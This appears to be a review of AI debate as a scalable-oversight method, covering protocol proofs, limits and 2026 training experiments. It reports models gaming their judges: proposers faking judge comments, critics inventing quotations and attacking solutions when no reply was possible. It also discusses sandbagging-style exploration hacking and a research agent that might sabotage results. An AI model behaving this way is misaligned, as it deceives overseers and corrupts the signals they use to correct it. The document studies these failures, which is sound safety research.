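When all ten sub-claims have to be true, ρ is 10. It could be that exactly one sub-claim is wrong every time, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. Each would then be wrong only 10% of the time, but the conclusion would always be wrong. A majority vote with a comfortable lead is much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, and ρ is about 4.

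#### What the proof guarantees

If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her sub-claims and has a stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels into which she breaks the claim. If she is sometimes wrong, Bob can limit her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best in training by giving correct answers.

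These rewards are very small when ρ is large. With three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of at least 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Smaller rewards mean that training takes more debates to distinguish honest from dishonest play.

The proof also puts a useful limit on Bob's work only if each claim has few sub-claims. The upper bound on the computation he needs grows more than eightfold with each sub-claim Alice adds to a step. With ten sub-claims, the bound already includes a factor of about a billion, so the proof offers no practical assurance about a vote among 99 papers.

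The proof uses a Stackelberg game, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. It shows that a good response exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one requires the right answers. In practice, training would have to find the response without them. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one.

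An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and have since joined as authors. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

Alice also loses, on average, if her claim is true but her only argument for it is unstable. According to the 2025 paper, the rules can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one, so they reject both. Buhl and colleagues think this makes debate less useful but not less safe, because people get no answer instead of a wrong one. The problem Barnes and Christiano described therefore partly remains, since honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones still can't win. But Alice needs only one stable argument, and training gives her a reason to look for it.

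### The sensitivity-based protocol

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with simpler rules. Before the debate, everyone agrees on how sub-claims combine to support a claim, such as by majority vote, and on how fragile an argument may be. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim under the agreed rule.
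2. Bob checks how few errors in her answers would overturn the claim. If the argument is more fragile than the agreed limit allows, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the sub-claims at random, and it becomes the claim for the next round.

At the bottom level, a person judges the claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's and loses if it doesn't.

#### Checking a majority of papers

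Li and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most papers in a field support a certain assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice says that 66 of them support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a misdescribed one, which is slightly better than one in four.

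If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, she may have misdescribed just one, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50.

Suppose each paper's support rests on 99 smaller claims in the same way, and each of those rests on 99 more. The debate then has three levels, and Bob has to pick a false sub-claim three times in a row.

| Sub-claims said to support each claim | Worst chance of picking a false one | Worst chance over three levels | Debates needed to catch the lie 99% of the time |
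|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | About 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 | About 300 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |

With the larger majority, 300 debates replace checking nearly a million bottom-level claims. With the smaller one, random checking saves nothing, because checking all 125,000 bottom-level claims that Alice relies on would take less work. This is why Bob may object to the second argument before checking any of it.

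Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, so he can see where an error would matter without knowing which papers Alice has misdescribed.

#### How Bob chooses

Sub-claims aren't always equally important, so Bob decides how often to check each one by giving it a weight. He makes the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that the weights of any set of errors large enough to overturn the claim add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total is called the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, and it is the same number as the ρ in prover-estimator debate.

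In the example with 66 papers, Bob can give each of them a weight of 1/17 and the other papers none. Any set of errors that overturns the majority includes at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then checks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1 in 3.9 chance of picking a false one. With *d* levels, he exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

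#### A stronger guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best response depends on how Alice lies, so he has to keep adapting to her during training. In the debate Li and colleagues study, he can check an argument the same way whoever makes it. Their result also holds for every question, not just on average.

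If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest Alice never loses under these rules, so repeating the debate can only hurt a liar. But if the judge answered a random 1% of the final questions wrongly, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 300 debates. The judge would then have to count her losses, expecting about three if she is honest and seven or eight if she is a liar whom Bob exposes in one of every 64 debates.

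The rules also leave people to decide whether a majority of papers is good enough evidence for the claim, and whether the 99 papers on Alice's list are the right ones to count. If she has left out papers that disagree with her, her claim may be wrong even if everything she says about the others is true.

### The limit on what any such protocol can do

Li and colleagues also prove that, if human judgement is a black box, no other protocol can do much better on the same argument. Suppose the argument has *d* levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step. Anyone who wants to reach the right verdict with a probability of 1 − ε has to consult human judgement at least

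(1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d*

times. For 99% reliability over three levels, that is at least 63 times if ρ is 4 and 122,500 times if ρ is 50. Bob's random checks need less than five times as many. For a fixed level of reliability, no protocol can do *asymptotically* better, which means that any improvement is limited to a constant factor, however large the argument becomes.

A single-level argument shows why. Suppose the claim depends on 50 papers all being right, and a checker reads only ten of them. However the checker chooses, at least one paper has at most a 20% chance of being read. If that paper is the only wrong one, at least 80% of the time the checker sees exactly what they would have seen if the claim were true. Having an honest Bob, seeing the argument's whole structure and questioning Alice at length don't help, because she can say the same things whether or not the claim is true.

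The limit counts both the questions that people actually answer and Bob's predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this limit because, although a person answers only one question, Bob has to go through the whole argument to find out which question to ask.

Getting around the limit would require some knowledge of what is inside the black box. Computer scientists have powerful methods for checking computations whose inner workings they can see, but Li and colleagues doubt that these would work for human judgement, because the methods would need something like the code behind that judgement.

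A related paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and develops ways to check a single model instead. According to Li and colleagues, these methods require either that the argument still holds when a small share of the human judgements are wrong, or that the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of a stable argument. The second avoids the limit by assuming more about the black box, but it is hard to see why human judgement would follow such a pattern.

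### True conclusions that depend on every step

One objection is that many true conclusions rest on long arguments in which every step matters. A mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong, and a single misplaced comma in the contract from the 2023 paper can be very costly. If an argument has 1,000 steps that all have to be right, its sensitivity is 1,000, and Bob would do better to check them all than to pick steps at random.

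Alice can't avoid this by dividing the argument differently. If she split 1,024 steps in half ten times, each claim would have only two sub-claims and a sensitivity of 2. But Bob would have to pick the half containing the flaw ten times in a row, and his chance of doing so could still be as low as 1 in 1,024.

Li and colleagues reply that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step but fails if any step is wrong. A rough calculation supports this. If 50 judgements each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 8%. If 66 out of 99 papers are in favour, we would expect three or four errors among the 66 at the same error rate, far too few to change the majority.

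This is a good reason not to trust such an argument, but its conclusion may still be true. A research plan's safety may depend on every one of its precautions working. The laboratory director could not get such a plan approved under the newer rules, even if the system defending it was honest. Refusing approval may be right when a mistake could hurt someone, but it also means that debate can't help with some of the decisions people would most like to use it for.

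It isn't clear how many true conclusions have a stable argument. The physics debates are not encouraging, because the researchers' half-written honest argument had about 30 steps, and if every step had to be right, its sensitivity was at least 30. Questions about what most of the evidence shows are more promising, since many studies can support the same answer and a few can be wrong without changing it.

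The 2025 paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, where long chains of steps do no harm, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on imprecise evidence. This might work well for a scientific paper that combines a proof with experimental results. It wouldn't help with the research plan, which depends on many separate judgements that Lean can't check.

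### Tests with real models

The papers that introduced the three sets of rules contain proofs but no experiments. The 2023 paper also comes with a machine-checked proof, in Lean, of one of its main theorems. This proof shows that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that real models or people meet those assumptions.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used questions about long stories from QuALITY, a dataset also used in earlier debate experiments. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same small Llama model, with one billion parameters in the main experiment and three or eight billion in later ones. Both could see the story. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge.

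They updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch to increase its reward. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and in the main experiment it behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

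Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, but they argue that the problem lies in how models learn as well as in their size. Their experiment can't really separate these two causes. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant sub-claims never reaches the situation the theory describes. The model they trained has eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and training it for 120 rounds took four days.

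In one respect, though, the task was easier than the real one, because the estimator learned from the larger models' verdicts on its sub-claims. Under the actual rules, human judgement settles only the claim at the end of each debate. The estimator still failed to improve, which suggests that giving accurate probabilities for loosely worded claims is difficult in itself.

The experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws or check whether the prover used any. They recommend training an estimator that gives reliable probabilities and a prover that produces sensible sub-claims before trying arguments with hard-to-find flaws. No published experiment appears to have tried any of the three sets of rules with human debaters or judges.

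## What happens when models are trained by debate

Training by debate works only if rewarding a model for winning makes it honest. To test this, researchers have to train models and see what they learn.

The original plan was self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself and is trained to make more of the kinds of argument that win. OpenAI compared this to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. But the winner of a debate is chosen by a judge rather than determined by the rules, as in Go, so a model can win more often either by giving better answers or by learning which wrong answers the judge accepts.

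Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing the task any better. Judge hacking is one form of it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a clear example without an opposing debater. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned from those verdicts. Zhou stopped it from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers it judged correct from 72% to 94%, but the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two did not grow when Zhou rewarded true answers instead.

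One remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1%. But the remedy worked because the judge could solve most of the problems itself, and people want to use debate for questions the judge can't solve.

### Early training on hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. Their debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Radhakrishnan had tried training models to debate in 2023 but found no significant gain in judge accuracy.

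The debater started as a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, trained to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. In self-play, the side being trained wrote two speeches at each turn instead of one, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, then gave its confidence in that side for each version of the debate. This training, which never used the correct answers, made the model more likely to write the speech that had led to higher confidence.

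The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before self-play, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. When consultants were trained to persuade the same judge unopposed, the judge accepted their assigned answers about half the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

The debaters learned to quote about twice as many words from the story. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had played no part in their training. This was much less true of consultants, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

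Training with an opponent therefore seems to have discouraged empty persuasion. The judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, so rebuttals contributed little to this effect. The experiment couldn't test whether training makes a model choose the correct answer, because the researchers assigned the answers and the model practised defending the wrong one half the time.

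### Training a model whose answers face a critic

In the August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model chose its own answer. It acted as the proposer, solving problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The same model, given different instructions, then criticised the solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right, and each side was rewarded with its share of the judge's votes.

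The judge stayed fixed while both debating roles were trained. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The proposer initially solved slightly fewer than the judge but soon solved more, just as a new model might surpass the older one that developers use to supervise it.

The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, where the judge sees the solution without any criticism of it, and with training that rewarded correct answers. They measured accuracy on problems not used in training.

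| What determined the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (ordinary RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Rewarding the true answers shows roughly how much better a perfect judge would have done than the real one. Debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of that difference. The percentage is less certain than it looks. It rests on four debate runs, three RLAIF runs and only one run with true answers. If that last figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap.

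#### Why holding the peak matters more than its height

The two-point gain is small. The larger difference came after the peak, when accuracy fell under ordinary RLAIF but held steady under debate.

A developer with an answer key could save copies of the model during training and keep the best one. But that developer could use the key as the reward and wouldn't need a judge. Without a key, the developer would see only the reward, which kept rising under ordinary RLAIF. So only someone who knew when to stop training could have obtained the 72.6% score.

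The judge's own performance followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts 65 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones scores 0.76, while a judge that accepts the same 65 and 20 of the wrong ones scores 0.34. The coefficient fell steadily under ordinary RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

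Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep training stable with two players learning at once, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each debate batch to train the proposer's solutions. Debate therefore took longer to reach its peak, and the proposer may also have had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge.

#### What the models learned to do

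Without a critic, the proposer learned to write with great authority, skip steps and declare problems flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions also included comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts but developed the other habits to a lesser extent. The critic did not become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out missing steps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and made exaggerated claims in bold and capital letters.

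Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for one side, whatever the facts. Irving and colleagues had hoped both debaters would end up telling the truth. The 2026 results support the narrower claim that rewarding wins can make the proposer more accurate even if the critic learns to mislead.

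Training rewards also overcame instructions to give wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to answer incorrectly, and at first its accuracy was very low. One response mentioned the instruction. After training, its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test. A model that has learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

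#### Why critiques needed a word limit

The critic's dishonesty becomes a problem when the critic wins too often. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, the proposer gets no extra reward for being right.

The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its argument to a finished solution, whereas the proposer has to prepare for any possible criticism. The judge also tended to favour long critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for going over, but let the critic reason privately at any length. All three limits worked, though with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

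A critic limited to 100 words can point out a wrong multiplication, but it may not be able to explain a subtle mistake in a long argument. The researchers think debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players, and they would like to find a less restrictive method.

Other changes to the training didn't help. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Requiring short numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall quickly. In preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than ordinary RLAIF.

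A fix for one way of gaming the reward can encourage another. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from documents, using word overlap and similar measures as the reward. A penalty for bad formatting, meant to prevent gaming, led models to copy the documents almost word for word.

#### What a rebuttal adds

Letting the proposer answer the critic brought no benefit with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then solve fewer problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate.

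This judge did worst with no critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also reply. When it could reply, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. But rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts when Elasky and colleagues used untrained debaters.

In the rebuttals written for the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer responded with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides. This may be because a critic's false quotation is less convincing once the proposer has denied it.

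### A critic that learned to win too often

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who also trained a proposer and critic on mathematics in 2026. In that experiment, the proposer became more accurate while the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

Both debaters were Qwen models with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with eight billion. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. This happened more slowly with a Qwen judge as capable as the debaters.

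The proposer kept improving while correct solutions were losing because training compares its attempts with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most right solutions lose, but each is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. That advantage disappears only if the judge accepts both kinds at the same rate.

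Differences in setup could explain why judge hacking was worse here. The critic always had the last word, and it could write up to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than the 150 words Kenton and colleagues allowed. Their critic also dominated without a length limit, so the two experiments agree more than their main results suggest.

The problems were easier too. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and the judge could assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to reach its answer in fewer tokens. Accuracy rose in every run, including those without a critic, although adding a critic raised it further when Llama was the judge. These results come from a single random seed, so the differences between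 formats could partly be luck.

### Does the critic need training?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen model scored every pair. They could then calculate what would happen if the proposer picked its highest-scoring solution from a random sample and the critic picked its most damaging critique.

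If someone draws *n* times from *N* solutions, putting each one back, and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked *k*th from the bottom is

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen if *n* is 1 and an 18% chance if *n* is 10. Raising *n* therefore shifts the proposer's answers towards whatever the judge prefers, much as training would, but without changing the model.

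On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be right. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and also helped with formal proofs in Lean and with ARC puzzles. But picking the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy.

Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. To check that the gains did not come just from generating more text, the researchers gave a proposer with no critic the same total number of tokens for reasoning. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on the proofs.

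These best-of-*N* results don't necessarily conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In training, a model can learn a trick on one problem and apply it to thousands of others. Best-of-*N* selection doesn't allow this because it works on one problem at a time.

When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, reward hacking began sooner, and skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because the judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic could therefore keep missing the same trick, while training would give a critic an incentive to expose it.

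Arcadia Alignment's team does not conclude that training the critic is useless. The main results came from only 28 problems and were too noisy to rule out a small effect. The researchers may also have put too little pressure on the proposer to reach the point where an ordinary critic fails. To save money, they turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics sometimes gave the judge good reason to doubt them by announcing and withdrawing several flaws before finding a real one.

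### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic that can recognise a wrong answer can also learn to show the judge that it is wrong. They kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time with an answer key. They rewarded one critic for classifying solutions correctly and another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

The first critic learned to classify solutions fairly well, but the second made only slow progress. Unlike a critic in an ordinary debate, the second critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The two critics' rewards are also not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the model could often tell who was right without being able to persuade the judge.

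The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked, or it may have been too slow to change its initial judgment. Kenton and colleagues did not examine the transcripts closely enough to say which. Either problem would limit what debate can achieve, because training a better critic helps only if the judge responds to better criticism. Either could also help explain why debate was less accurate than training on true answers.

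The scoring rule made persuasion harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the solution was sound. Even after a critic showed a serious error in one step, the judge still had to work out the answer independently. If the rule had been to reject any seriously flawed solution, the error would have been enough to decide.

### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers could detect reward hacking in mathematics because answers can be marked automatically, but people mostly want an AI judge for tasks where that is impossible, such as open-ended research or writing code that is easy to maintain. Some of these tasks would suit debate better than mathematics did, because a critic could win by showing one serious flaw. But in questions of taste or value, the judge may have no fact to check, and a persuasive or flattering answer could be much harder to resist.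 Kenton and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over.

A Google DeepMind experiment on moral questions shows how rewarding good arguments can go wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and learned from its own preferences. Those preferences were reasonable before training. When the model preferred the same argument whichever of the two came first, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time.

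Training made the model more decisive. On difficult moral choices, reordering the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it became more likely to accept a misleading framing of a problem, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It still sided with whoever was telling the story about 44% of the time. The model had no opponent, so this was not a test of debate, but a judge who rewards arguments for sounding decisive could have the same effect on both debaters.

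For tasks like these, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models, then checking the results with a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it might miss tricks that fool both. In Zhou's experiment, a judge that was more than three times the model's size and had not been used in training accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards.

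## What a won debate would justify approving

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, but people will often want help deciding whether to go ahead with a plan. In the original paper, Irving and colleagues allowed for debates about proposed actions, and for a system that acts in steps, such as a robot, they suggested one debate per action during training.

### Turning a plan into a claim

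"Should we approve this research plan?" is hard to debate because it combines what would happen, how much that would matter and what else the laboratory could do. The laboratory director could instead ask for a debate on a narrower claim, such as "this plan has no serious undisclosed drawback", which the opponent can defeat with one example. If the experiment would take over a freezer that holds another team's samples, the opponent can point this out and the director can check the freezer's booking sheet.

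The director has to define "serious" and "undisclosed" first. Otherwise the debaters can argue about what the words mean. A cost might count as serious if it exceeds $50,000 or involves a risk of injury, and as undisclosed if the written plan doesn't mention it.

If the plan's defender wins, the director learns that an opponent with every reason to name a serious hidden drawback failed to name a convincing one. This is useful but doesn't show that the plan is worth doing. The defender of a plan openly described as one that will probably fail could win this debate easily. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also points out that a correct verdict doesn't control everything else the debaters convey.

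### What the claim leaves out

In the holiday debate, Alice and Bob could name any destination. If the judge can compare any two places, Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best one. But if one system must defend the laboratory's plan and the other must attack it, neither has a reason to mention a cheaper experiment that would answer the same question. The director could let the opponent propose a rival plan, but would then need to be able to compare the two plans.

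Such a comparison may depend on values. One plan might give results sooner and the other use fewer animals. Debaters can help the director find out how many animals each plan needs, but someone still has to decide how much the animals matter. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that two options are too different to compare. If Alice argues this about Alaska and Bali, Bob could defeat her argument by naming an advantage of Bali that she can't match with an incomparable advantage of Alaska. But if the judge accepts claims of incomparability too readily, debaters could use them to avoid every hard question.

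Predictions are another problem because the director may have to decide years before anyone knows whether they were right. If Alice describes a plausible way for the plan to go well, Bob can describe an equally plausible way for it to go badly. Bob's reply may show that plausible stories can't settle the question. But Irving and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable forecast, and they leave the problem open.

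Forecasts also tend to combine many pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it. This doesn't address evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten papers that each suggest a new AI system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would be, even if none contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate rules have no satisfactory way to handle this.

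### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people a week or two. It then sends back a report, and the company resets the datacentre. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

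#### Good human input

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They worry mainly about systematic mistakes by the people who judge the small claims at the end of each debate. A model usually stands in for these people, and it would also have to predict their verdicts accurately. A scheming model might misrepresent those verdicts on purpose. Trial debates could measure human error in mathematics, but the results might not carry over to questions without known answers.

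#### Honest play learned in training

The rules have to make honesty the best strategy, and training has to find that strategy. For the rules, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that explores every possible argument and has a person judge each one. They assume that this process would usually reach the truth and that debate would give nearly the same answers with far less work. The second assumption requires stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues had no evidence yet that such arguments exist for the relevant questions. The version they had in mind, prover-estimator debate, also lacks cross-examination, so a debater might shift the meaning of a word without being caught.

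They say they have only weak evidence that training would find honest play. Algorithms can quickly solve simple games in which every strategy fits in a table, but debate isn't one of them. Training might also take a very long time if a model has to turn its intuitions into enormous step-by-step arguments. In the training experiments so far, the model proposing answers became more accurate while its critic learned to mislead.

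#### Adequate exploration

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the behaviour that a model tries. A model could therefore avoid making a good counterargument so that training never rewards making it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training would seem to the company to have finished, although the model could have received more reward by debating honestly.

One test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas like this but no reliable method, and they call that lack a major gap in their case. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) has since examined the problem in models built to hold back.

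#### Honesty that lasts

An agent might behave well only while it expects training to change it, so the company would keep training it during use. Debates would cover every action and answer, and the company would regularly train the agent on the verdicts. The final report would go through several debates and have to pass all of them. Buhl and colleagues consider the argument for this premise straightforward, as long as the company sets up the training correctly and retrains often enough.

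#### Low stakes

The whole case also assumes low stakes, meaning that no single error is catastrophic. The idea comes from Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). If a system starts to behave badly in such a setting, people can retrain it before it does anything irreversible.

Suppose one decision can do at most ρ worth of damage, *k* measures the delay before retraining, and the system makes *T* decisions in total. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to grow no faster than

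ρ × *k* × √*T*.

If the system makes 100 times as many decisions, the limit on its total loss rises only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But if ρ includes the loss of everything people care about, the limit is too high to be useful.

Buhl and colleagues apply this by estimating how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions per run, each has a 5% chance of being bad, and sabotage takes five bad ones. If the errors are independent, about one run in 400 contains five or more. But the average is one bad action per run, so if bad actions always came in groups of five, sabotage could succeed in one run out of five. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate its actions across runs, but the researchers note that copies of the same model might coordinate anyway.

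They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques, though they think further research could make it much stronger. Three of them later co-wrote the 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which argues that debate may not work for judging whether a new AI system is safe. Even after the debaters break that question down, experts may disagree about some of the sub-claims.

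### A thousand decisions or one

If a judge reaches the wrong verdict in 5% of debates, about 50 of every 1,000 training debates will produce the wrong reward. Training may well still work if those errors are random.

Now suppose the director uses the same judge once, to decide whether to release a genetically modified insect. The verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, and no later debate could undo the release, because nobody could recapture the insects.

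Even the 5% figure doesn't tell the director how likely an approved plan is to be dangerous. That also depends on how many dangerous plans people submit. If the judge approves 95% of safe plans and 5% of dangerous ones, the results for 1,000 plans would be:

| Dangerous plans submitted | Dangerous plans approved | Safe plans approved | Approved plans that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 940.5 | 0.05% |
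| 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| 900 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

If nobody can recognise a dangerous plan without the debate, the director won't know which row applies.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) says that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm, and recommends that high-stakes systems have a supervisor they can ask for help. This makes sense when the supervisor knows the answer, but people use debate because the supervisor may not know it.

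Two premises of the safety case fail when one error could be catastrophic. The decision is no longer low-stakes, and retraining comes too late to keep the system honest. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system propose many actions and debating them before it takes any, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

### Repeating the debate or declining to decide

The director could require a plan to win several debates. How much this helps depends on why the judge makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of dangerous plans would win a single debate. In the middle column below, the results of a plan's debates are independent of each other. In the last column, 4% of dangerous plans contain a flaw that the judge always misses.

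| Debates the plan must win | Dangerous plans approved, independent errors | Dangerous plans approved, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4.01% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 4.00% |

Repeating the debate helps if the opponent missed the flaw by bad luck and might find it next time, but not if every debate involves the same false belief or leaves out the same option. Requiring a plan to win every debate also means rejecting some good plans. A safe plan with an independent 95% chance of winning each debate has only an 86% chance of winning three in a row.

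Bringing in different judges may not help much either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they provide about as much independent information as

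*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. For these three, *r* was 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of leading ones doubled its independent information, to 3.8 judges' worth, but its majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the original three.

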